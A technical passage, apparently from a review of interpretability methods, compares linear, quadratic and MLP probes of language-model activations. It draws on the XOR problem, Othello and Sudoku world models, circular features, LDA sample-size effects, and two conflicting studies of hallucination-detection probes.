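An MLP probe has no single direction, because the change in activations that would raise its score fastest differs from one input to another. Comparing the weights of two MLP probes doesn't help either, because probes that compute the same function could have weights that look unrelated. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges the weight matrices but leaves every output the same.

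Any measure that uses only the probes' outputs can compare different kinds of probe, such as a linear probe and an MLP. These measures include differences in accuracy or AUROC, agreement in how the probes rank layers and models, kappa, rank correlation, the overlap of top-ranked examples and the correlation of scores. For two linear probes, the correlation of scores equals the Mahalanobis cosine. It is best to compute this correlation before the logistic function turns scores into probabilities, because most probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 and their correlation mainly reflects whether the predicted classes match.

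The baseline is harder to measure for MLP probes because they vary with their random starting weights as well as with the training sample. Khatri trained each probe only once and lists the lack of a comparison between seeds as a limitation. A fair test would train several MLP probes from different starting weights and on different halves of the data, then compare them with one another before comparing them with a linear probe. If two MLP probes that differ only in their seed agree on 95% of verdicts, and an MLP probe and a linear probe agree on 94%, the choice of probe family has made almost no difference.

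## When a property is stored in a form a linear probe cannot read

An MLP probe sometimes predicts a property much more accurately than a linear probe, even though both read the same activations and have plenty of training data. One explanation is that the activations encode the property in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

### Four clusters and a product

Suppose the activations fall into four equally common clusters, centred at $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The label is positive when the two components have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. This is the exclusive-or problem, and neither component alone helps predict the label.

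Both classes have their mean at the origin, so subtracting the means gives zero, and neither difference of means nor LDA yields a direction. Logistic regression does not find one either, because its loss is convex and has zero slope at $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, which makes that point the minimum. The fitted probe gives every example a probability of one half. In a finite sample the class means differ slightly by chance, and all three rules return a direction that is only noise.

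No other direction improves the AUROC. For $w = (w_1, w_2)$, the positive clusters score $\pm(w_1+w_2)$ and the negative ones $\pm(w_1-w_2)$. Both sets are symmetric about zero, so every pair in which the positive example scores higher has a mirror-image pair in which it scores lower. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, and it stays there if each cluster is a round cloud instead of a point.

A direction that ranks examples no better than guessing can still reach 75% accuracy if a researcher searches for the best threshold. With $w = (1,1)$, the positive clusters score 2 and −2, and both negative clusters score 0, so a threshold at 1 classifies three of the four clusters correctly.

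The product $h_1 h_2$ is 1 for every matching cluster and −1 for the others, so a quadratic probe separates the classes perfectly. An MLP probe can do it with two hidden ReLU units, because

$$g(h_1+h_2) + g(-h_1-h_2) = |h_1+h_2|,$$

which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. Along the diagonal, then, the label depends on how far an activation lies from zero and not on which side it lies. The side can carry a second property, which a linear probe reads without trouble, and someone who has found that second property may never suspect that the same direction also carries the first.

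In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ran this test with the two signs spread over 64-component vectors. Across five random seeds, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) averaged 0.501 for linear probes and 1.000 for quadratic probes.

If a network multiplied the two features and wrote the product along a third direction, a linear probe would succeed. When only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the layer may hold just the two features, and the probe multiplies them. The information is present in either case, but we cannot tell from the two probes' scores whether the network ever combines the features.

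### The Othello network

The best-known dispute over what linear probes can miss concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line, so a square can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given each game only as a list of the squares played, without the rules or the disc positions, and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

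To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Answering "empty" every time misclassifies 47% of squares. Linear probes misclassified between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer. MLP probes with one hidden layer misclassified 11.3% after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh.

The MLP probes may have computed the board from whatever record of the moves the activations contained. To check, the researchers fitted both kinds of probe to an untrained copy of the network. On this copy, the linear probes had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9% and the MLP probes 25.4% to 26.4%. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP lowered the error rate by at most 2.5 percentage points on the untrained network, but by as many as 20.5 on the trained one. This is good evidence that training put something into the activations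 that the MLP probes could read, although the untrained network may also hold the list of moves in a less usable form than the trained one does.

They then tested whether the network used the information that the MLP probes read. In each of 1,000 cases, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then ran the rest of the network's computation. They compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board and counted the mismatches. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. For boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. They concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

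In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. With these labels, linear probes could read almost the whole board. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

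| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's, and let $o$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". A black disc is mine on black's turn and yours on white's turn, so $o = ct$. Multiplying both sides by $t$, and using $t^2 = 1$, gives

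$$c = o\,t.$$

If the network stores ownership along one direction and whose turn it is along another, the activations for an occupied square form four clusters at $(\pm1, \pm1)$. The colour of the disc then depends on whether the signs match.

This account also roughly predicts the accuracy of the linear colour probes. A linear probe can easily read whether a square is empty, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53% of squares plus half of the other 47%, or about 76%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0%. The best linear probe in the original paper reached 79.6%, perhaps because some squares tend to hold one colour.

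We can also test the formula without new labels. On black's turns $c = o$, and on white's turns $c = -o$. Linear colour probes fitted separately to black's turns and white's turns should therefore both work, but their colour directions should be opposite. Pooling the two sets of positions makes the directions cancel.

Other evidence favours ownership as the variable the network uses. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe direction to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the gradient method with its MLP probe. Pushing a square towards "empty" left an average of 0.02. They also found attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Their untrained-network baseline is less useful, because linear probes on that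 network were at most 37% accurate, which is worse than answering "empty" everywhere. The untrained figures from the earlier paper are a better comparison.

Nanda and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the original ones, and they mostly are. The MLP probes had found information that the network used. The mistake was to infer that the network encoded the board nonlinearly because linear probes for colour had failed. Later work supports the revised account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for ownership also worked in a separately trained network, and even in a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy at identifying board positions without supervision. That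 supports the claim that such networks learn the board, but it is weaker evidence on whether they encode it linearly.

### When the label is the wrong variable

An MLP probe can outperform a linear one because the researcher chose a label that differs from the variable the network stores. To check for this, researchers can split the data by a second variable, such as whose turn it is, the language of the text or whether a sentence contains a negation, and fit a linear probe to each part. If these probes work but a linear probe fitted to all the data fails, the way the network encodes the property probably depends on the second variable.

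Relabelling can make almost any code look linear. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this problem with a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of the distance but a linear representation of the squared distance, which someone starting from Newton's law may consider the natural quantity. A low error rate after relabelling doesn't show which description is better. In the Othello case, the new labels are better supported because the same change worked for the whole board, adding the directions changed the predicted moves as expected, and the attention heads alternated with the turns.

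Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, provide a more recent parallel. They trained an eight-layer transformer that solved 97.5% of new Sudoku puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell levelled off at about 80% accuracy, but linear probes for whether a given digit already appeared in a given row, column or box made no errors in the middle layers. Neither did linear probes for which digits could still go in an empty cell. If $r$, $c$ and $b$ are 1 when the digit is already present in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 otherwise, then the digit is still possible exactly when $r + c + b = 0$, which a threshold on a weighted sum can test.

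To test whether the network used these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow copied the row, column and box components for a digit from the activations just after it was placed in a cell into the activations just before. This changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases. The parallel with Othello is inexact, because ownership and turn determine a disc's colour, whereas a digit can be present in a cell's row, column and box while the cell is empty. A probe given only those three facts could not reliably recover the cell's contents, however flexible it was. The 80% ceiling may therefore reflect missing information as well as the form of the code.

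Some apparent gaps between linear and nonlinear probes come from comparing an MLP with something weaker than a trained linear probe. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 combinations of model and task. In 61 of them, the answer was readable with the logit lens, which applies the network's own output matrix to activations from earlier layers. One more needed the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction. Five were readable only by an MLP probe, and five by none of these methods. The paper describes the five MLP-only cases as nonlinearly encoded, but neither lens is trained on the task's labels, as a linear probe would be. In each of these cases, the answer could lie along a direction that the output matrix ignores, and a linear probe might have found it.

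### Days, months and other circles

Some properties need more than one direction because of their own structure. The days of the week repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and no arrangement along a line can preserve that. A circle can. If $\alpha$ numbers the days from 0 to 6, the natural code is the pair

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for codes of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To exclude properties that merely happen to have several parts, they call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while breeds of dog, each with its own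 direction, would be parts that never occur together.

They looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 by a measure of irreducibility.

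Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activations to the circle, replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, so a clear geometric code does not guarantee that a model can do the matching arithmetic.

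The probe in these experiments was linear and had two outputs, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A linear probe with a single output for the day number would fail, because along any one direction the score rises and then falls around the circle, so days on the rising side get similar scores to days on the falling side. An MLP could recover the number from the same two components. The gap between the two probes would disappear if the researcher replaced the number with the cosine and sine, much as the Othello gap disappeared with new labels. Engels and colleagues say that their features are linear in that they lie in a small flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

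Storing a property on a circle also limits which yes-or-no questions a linear probe can answer. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a weighted sum of the two coordinates can pick out any single day of the week or a run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend. On a circle of months, it cannot pick out those with 31 days, because they are scattered around the year. The answer changes ten times around the circle, and a polynomial of degree $\ell$ in the two coordinates can change sign at most $2\ell$ times, so a probe needs a polynomial of at least degree five to answer this question.

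That limit applies only if the probe can use nothing but the circle. Real activations have thousands of components, and if the average vectors for the twelve months differ in enough other ways, you can find a weighted sum that fits any given labelling of the months. A linear probe could then score perfectly on month length by memorizing each month's answer, without using anything the network had stored about month length.

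Lee and Kondor tested the general pattern with labels that alternate around a circle. With $2N$ points, the label changes $2N$ times, so separating the two labels requires a polynomial of degree $N$. The exclusive-or case is $N = 2$. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, probes of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance, while probes of degree $N$ scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points.

### Which probe families depend on the choice of coordinates

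Polynomials have a special place among probe families, according to a theorem by Lee and Kondor. Their argument starts at the last layer of a language model, where a matrix $\Lambda$ turns the activations $h$ into a score for every possible next token. Suppose a second network has activations $h_*$ and a matrix $\Lambda_*$, and gives exactly the same scores on every input:

$$\Lambda_* h_* = \Lambda h.$$

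Suppose also that the two activation vectors have the same length $d$, that the first network's activations span all $d$ dimensions, and that both matrices have rank $d$. Then $\Lambda_*$ has a left inverse, and multiplying both sides by it gives $h_* = Mh$ for a single matrix $M$, which the other assumptions make invertible. If the scores also include constant terms, the relation can include a fixed shift, giving the affine change of coordinates $h_* = Mh + v$.

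The network's output gives no reason to prefer one of these sets of coordinates over another. Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe family should not prefer one either, so if it contains a probe $f(h)$, it should also contain $f(Mh+v)$ for every invertible $M$ and every shift $v$. Otherwise a property could seem readable in one network and unreadable in its twin. Linear probes meet this condition because a weighted sum of $Mh + v$ is a weighted sum of $h$ plus a constant. Full quadratic probes also meet it, but a quadratic probe restricted to 50 chosen products of components does not, because one product in the old coordinates generally becomes a sum of many in the new ones.

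The theorem also requires the family of probes to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that it contains every weighted sum of its probes and that a finite list of functions generates all of them. Apart from the family that contains only the zero function, the only such families of continuous functions that stay the same under every affine change are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree one gives the linear probes, degree two gives the full quadratic probes, and no such family lies between them.

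With a single component, a finite-dimensional space of continuous functions that is closed under shifts can contain only polynomials, exponentials, sine waves and combinations of these. If the space is also closed under stretching, only polynomials remain. Stretching $e^x$, for instance, produces $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, and no finite list of functions generates them all. Stretching $x^2$ only multiplies it by a constant. Shifting $x^2$ by one gives $x^2 + 2x + 1$, and repeated shifts and subtractions yield $x$ and 1 separately, so a space that contains $x^2$ must contain every lower power.

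The theorem covers only families of probes that form a linear space, and some families with finitely many parameters do not. For example, an MLP probe with 64 hidden units has finitely many parameters, but adding two such probes generally takes 128 hidden units. The first layer of an MLP probe can absorb any affine change of coordinates, so these probes are as independent of the coordinates as polynomials are.

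The part of the argument that singles out affine changes holds only at the final layer, where a single matrix reads the activations. Most probes read middle layers, which feed into nonlinear layers that may not tolerate every affine change. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers could have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, and that these might justify richer probes. They also prove an approximate version of the theorem for networks with nearly equal outputs, but it too applies to the final layer. The polynomial hierarchy is a reasonable way to organise a search in middle layers, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a network's encoding to stop at any particular degree.

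The same principle applies to the rules that choose a probe from a family. Under $h_* = Mh$, LDA's direction changes but every score stays the same, because the direction accounts for the change in the covariance matrix as well as the change in the means. The difference of means does not account for the covariance matrix, so its scores generally change. Two linear probes can therefore disagree about one of the twin networks and agree about the other.

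### A product of two words

A full quadratic probe has many coefficients, so Lee and Kondor also used a rank-one version, which multiplies two weighted sums together and adds the lower-degree terms.

They tried it on subject–verb agreement, where the label records whether a subject and a verb match in number (singular or plural). The label is again the exclusive-or of two signs, one from each word. They trained 30 linear probes for each word in three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, then fitted a second probe to the resulting 60 scores. The table gives the second probe's AUROC.

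| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one quadratic | Gain of rank-one over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe includes the rank-one probe as a special case, but it did worse on new examples. Its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995, a clear sign of overfitting.

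The linear probes scored well above the AUROC of 0.5 expected in the ideal case. Unequal cluster sizes could explain this. If three quarters of the matching pairs were singular, a score that counted singular words would have an AUROC of 0.75, because it would rank the singular pairs above every mismatch and the plural pairs below.

These gains provide little evidence about how a language model stores agreement. The researchers took the subject and verb of every pair from different sentences, to stop the probes from using clues about which sentence a word came from. The model never processed the two words together, so its activations could not encode whether they agreed. The activations contained each word's grammatical number, and the rank-one probe multiplied the two values. The researchers also did not fit this probe to raw activations. Linear and bilinear probes that read the full activations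 of both words scored 20 to 32 points lower, so the two-stage method mattered at least as much as the quadratic term.

Lee and Kondor tried to detect responses that break a policy, either by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The label is the exclusive-or of whether the prompt is risky and whether the model refuses. Given one score for each of these, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906 and the rank-one probe reached 0.976. The sensible design for a safety monitor is to train a linear probe for each ingredient and multiply the results. That may be enough, and it doesn't require claiming that the model itself represents a "policy mismatch".

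### Word identity and inflection

In constructed tasks and board games, researchers can identify exactly which form a property takes. This is harder in ordinary language. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared linear and MLP probes across 25 language models on a word's identity ("walk" and "walked" count as the same word) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). The table shows accuracy on English text halfway through the layers of four of the models.

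| Model | Identity, linear | Identity, MLP | Inflection, linear | Inflection, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.665 | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.610 | 0.901 | 0.959 | 0.956 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.796 | 0.857 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.974 | 0.971 |

Linear and MLP probes predict inflection about equally well, which suggests a linear code. For identity, the MLP is far more accurate than the linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B but less accurate in Pythia-6.9B. Li and Subramani say that identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. That fits the accuracies in BERT-Base, where the MLP's lead grows from 5 points in the first layer to about 15 three quarters of the way through, but not those in the larger models, where the linear probe is usually ahead by the last layer.

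Li and Subramani also trained both kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word form had a random label. In the middle of BERT-Base, the MLP beat the linear probe by 14 points on the real labels and 21 on the random ones. They infer that some of the MLP's extra accuracy comes from memorisation. That is plausible, but both tasks require the probe to recognise the word. If the activations stored word identity in a nonlinear form, an MLP would recognise words better than a linear probe and gain on the random labels too.

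The cases where the linear probe outperforms the MLP are easier to interpret. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe identified 78% of words and the MLP 51%. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the figures were 53% and 7.5%. If the MLP could represent every linear probe and training found its best weights, it would do at least as well as the linear probe, however the network stored the information. This MLP could not represent every linear probe because it had only 64 hidden units. It had to compute scores for thousands of possible words from 64 numbers, while the linear probe could use every component of the activations. The linear probe's weights also came from an exact formula, while the MLP was trained by gradient descent with early stopping.

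## When the gap comes from how the probe was fitted

An MLP probe can score lower than a linear probe just because it has too few hidden units. Likewise, if a researcher fits a linear probe on too few examples, penalises its weights too little or stops training too early, an MLP may score higher even though a better-fitted linear probe would have matched it. Researchers can easily mistake this gap for evidence that the network encodes the property nonlinearly.

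### Why LDA needs so many examples

LDA multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. If we rotate the activations so that their components are uncorrelated within each class, LDA gives component $j$ the weight $\delta_j/\lambda_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the difference of means along that component and $\lambda_j$ is its within-class variance. Dividing by the variance accounts for the fact that a small difference along a direction that hardly varies can be better evidence than a large difference along a noisy one.

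The variances $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and researchers have to estimate them. For 4,096 components the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Even if every true eigenvalue is 1, the estimated ones spread out. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that with $n$ examples and $d$ components, both large, they fill the range from

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

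With 8,192 examples, two per dimension, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. LDA divides by these estimates, so it weights some directions 34 times as heavily as others that are equally noisy. It gives the most weight to directions that happened to vary little in the training sample. With 280 examples per dimension, the estimates range only from about 0.88 to 1.12, and the problem nearly disappears.

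We can calculate what these errors do to a probe's AUROC if the classes are balanced and Gaussian with the same covariance. Let $z$ again be the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible linear probe. LDA fitted on $n$ examples then reaches a ratio of about

$$s = \frac{z^2}{\sqrt{z^2 + 4d/n}}\;\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The fraction reflects noise in the two class means, and the square root on the right reflects noise in the covariance. If the true covariance is the identity, only the noise in the means degrades the difference-of-means probe. The table shows the AUROC of both probes for $d = 4{,}096$ and $z = 2.56$, where the best possible AUROC is 0.96.

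| Training examples | Examples per dimension | LDA | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 40,960 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1,146,880 | 280 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

LDA's scores do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so the results in its column hold for any true covariance. The last column shows the best case for the difference of means, because that method ignores the covariance, and the covariance here needs no correction.

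LDA needs far more data when the signal is weak. If the best possible AUROC is only 0.63, then $z^2$ is about 0.22, and with ten examples per dimension the noise term $4d/n$ is nearly twice that, so LDA's expected AUROC falls to 0.57. For the strong signal in the table, the same sample size lowers AUROC by only about 0.01.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) measured losses of this kind in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, using LDA probes that classify a language model's answers as correct or incorrect. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.632 with all 1.22 million training examples and 0.599 with a random 20,000. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 0.610 and 0.557. Starting from the full-data scores, the formula predicts about 0.58 and 0.55 for the smaller samples. These predictions are slightly low, but the formula shows why 20,000 examples were too few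 for a signal this weak.

### Shrinkage and L2 regularisation

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a simpler matrix that has no noisy small eigenvalues:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\, m I,$$

where $m$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each estimated eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\lambda + \alpha m$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the range from 0.09 to 2.9 becomes 0.54 to 1.96, and the largest weight is less than four times the smallest instead of 34 times. At $\alpha = 1$ the covariance no longer matters and LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means. The best setting depends on how much the true covariance matters and how badly the sample estimates it.

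The Ledoit–Wolf method computes $\alpha$ from the data, applying more shrinkage when sampling noise is large compared with the distance between $\hat\Sigma$ and the simpler matrix. It is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, which may not produce the most accurate probe, so some researchers instead choose the $\alpha$ that gives the highest AUROC on validation data. Bhandari and colleagues tried both methods. Their full training sets had hundreds of examples per dimension, so there was almost no noise to remove. On these sets, the Ledoit–Wolf value was below 0.0001, and even the tuned value changed the test AUROC by at most 0.010.

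Logistic regression doesn't estimate a covariance, but it has a similar problem. With more components than examples it can usually separate the training classes perfectly, and many directions will do so. L2 regularisation adds a penalty of $\lVert w\rVert^2/2C$ to the cross-entropy loss, so a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. At the minimum, the direction satisfies

$$w = C\sum_i \big(y_i - \sigma(s(h_i))\big)\, h_i.$$

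If $C$ is tiny, $w$ is close to zero and the probe gives every example a probability of about one half. With balanced classes, the sum is then proportional to $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. Logistic regression therefore becomes a difference-of-means probe under very strong regularisation, but can fit noise when regularisation is very weak. The penalty also depends on units, because a component with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, so researchers usually rescale every component to the same variance before fitting.

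The difference of means avoids the covariance problem, but it can still be noisy when there is too little data. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured the split-half agreement of difference-of-means directions, using 250 pairs of sentences for each concept. The average cosine was between 0.966 and 0.975 in seven language models, but 0.760 in gemma-2-2b. If the errors in the two halves are independent, gemma-2-2b's directions have about ten times as much noise relative to the signal, and it would need about 2,500 pairs to match the others.

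Henry reports that a probe trained on half of the pairs could still read the concepts easily in gemma-2-2b, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999 on the other half. Removing the estimated difference of means from the activations left the held-out score at about 0.95, whereas doing the same in GPT-2 lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64. This is probably because the contrasts between paired sentences spread over many more directions in gemma-2-2b, so averaging cancels the noise more slowly. Someone who used only the difference of means might have concluded that gemma-2-2b represents the concepts poorly.

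### A dispute over hallucination probes

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about probes for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Lee, Seo and Lim, in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that linear probes were enough. Bhandari and colleagues found that MLPs did considerably better than linear probes.

Lee and colleagues used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The models read ready-made answers, some factual and some hallucinated, instead of writing their own, and the probes used the activations at the last token. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each.

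| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 256 units | 0.952 |

The training sets had between 0.8 and 4.5 examples per dimension. The TruthfulQA training set had fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix had no inverse and plain LDA was impossible. Regularisation mattered a great deal, as expected at these sample sizes.

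The paper's best-known result is that shrinkage LDA closes "about 73%" of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 ($(0.920-0.834)/(0.952-0.834) = 0.73$). Lee and colleagues describe this as the gap between one-dimensional and full-dimensional classifiers, but regularised logistic regression also scores each example along a single direction, and simply finds a better one. Bhandari and colleagues later describe the result as closing most of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes, but it cannot show this because all three probes are linear.

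The MLP comparison is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. The difference between the MLP and regularised logistic regression was at most 0.002 in all nine combinations. The paper also reports that removing the difference of means from the activations reduced detection to chance (AUROC 0.499). That result is weak evidence, because logistic regression finds nothing whenever the two classes have the same mean, as in the exclusive-or problem. An MLP fitted to the remaining activations would have been a more informative test.

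Lee and colleagues also compared regularised logistic regression with twelve alternative designs, and none did better. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890 on the original datasets, while the twelfth applies only to transfer between datasets. Ten of the twelve ran logistic regression on transformed activations, such as the changes in vector length from layer to layer. These comparisons show that the transformations discarded useful information, but not whether the full activations contain anything that only a nonlinear probe could read.

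How the researchers fitted the probes mattered more than which family they came from. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, logistic regression scored 0.935 with the default penalty ($C = 1$) and 0.957 with a stronger one ($C = 0.001$). An MLP on the same layers scored 0.950, so it would have appeared to beat logistic regression fitted with the default penalty, but it lost to the version with the stronger penalty. Reducing the activations to 64 dimensions first lowered the MLP's score to 0.938. Scores also varied between MLP designs. On the original models, a two-layer MLP from earlier work scored 0.919 at the best layers, 0.033 below the MLP in the table.

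### Larger training sets and a different label

Bhandari and colleagues collected far more data. They asked three instruction-tuned models of 2 to 3 billion parameters 20,000 training questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and sampled 32 answers to each question. After each answer they added the word "True" or "False" and read the activations at that word. They labeled an example positive if the added word was right, so a correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" were both positive.

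They balanced the four combinations to prevent shortcuts. If correct answers tend to be short, a probe could use length to predict whether an answer is correct, but not whether the added word is right, because correct and incorrect answers each appear equally often with positive and negative labels. The added word alone doesn't predict the label either.

The smallest training set had 643,000 examples, and all three models had at least 280 examples per dimension. On new TriviaQA questions, LDA was the best linear probe in all three models, but an MLP with three hidden layers beat it each time. The MLP's AUROC was 0.759 against LDA's 0.711 in Gemma-2-2b, 0.687 against 0.610 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.732 against 0.632 in Qwen2.5-3B. This lead of 0.05 to 0.10 can't come from a badly estimated covariance, since shrinkage made almost no difference.

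The researchers then tested the same probes, without retraining them, on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things. A dash marks scores that were not significantly above chance.

| Model and dataset | MLP | LDA | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| Gemma-2-2b, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | – | – |
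| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.589 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.612 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.591 | 0.672 |

The MLP led in five of the six cases, so it probably had not merely fitted peculiarities of TriviaQA. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, all three linear probes beat it, and the difference-of-means probe led by 0.10. But that probe had scored only 0.541 on the TriviaQA validation data, so nobody choosing a probe by validation score would have picked it.

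Bhandari and colleagues report that models often responded to PopQA questions by asking which person or thing was meant, and that the study's automatic scoring marked these replies wrong. Qwen2.5-3B did this in 15.6% of its PopQA replies, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA. This may have contributed to the reversal but doesn't fully explain it, because Llama-3.2-3B did it even more often, in 21.7% of replies, and its MLP probe still ranked first.

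Limiting a probe to fewer dimensions is another form of regularisation, and the resulting loss in performance may not show up in the original data. With Gemma-2-2b's activations reduced to the 64 directions with the most variation, a newly trained MLP kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA.

### Why the two papers disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that neither result refutes the other.

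| | Lee and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | ready-made | written by the model |
| Label | factual or hallucinated | whether an added "True" or "False" is right |
| Models | 7–8 billion parameters, not instruction-tuned | 2–3 billion parameters, instruction-tuned |
| Training examples per dimension | 0.8–4.5 | 280–600 |
| Best linear probe | logistic regression with a strong penalty | LDA |
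| MLP | one hidden layer | three hidden layers, tuned for every layer of the model |

The label may be the most important difference. It marks whether the added word is right, which is the exclusive-or of whether the answer is correct and which word follows it. If the activations stored these two facts along separate directions, no linear probe could predict the label, but an MLP could do so by multiplying them. LDA, a linear probe, did better than chance, so the models must have combined the facts to some extent. The MLPs may have read more of what the models had combined, or done part of the combining themselves. Bhandari and colleagues call this an open question.

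In one experiment, they applied the probes to the last token of the answer, with no word added, to see whether the scores would still separate correct answers from wrong ones. In Gemma-2-2b, the MLP probe reached an AUROC of 0.703, so it had apparently learned something about correctness itself. In the other two models, it did no better than chance. This would be expected if those probes relied on the added word, although activations also differ from token to token for other reasons.

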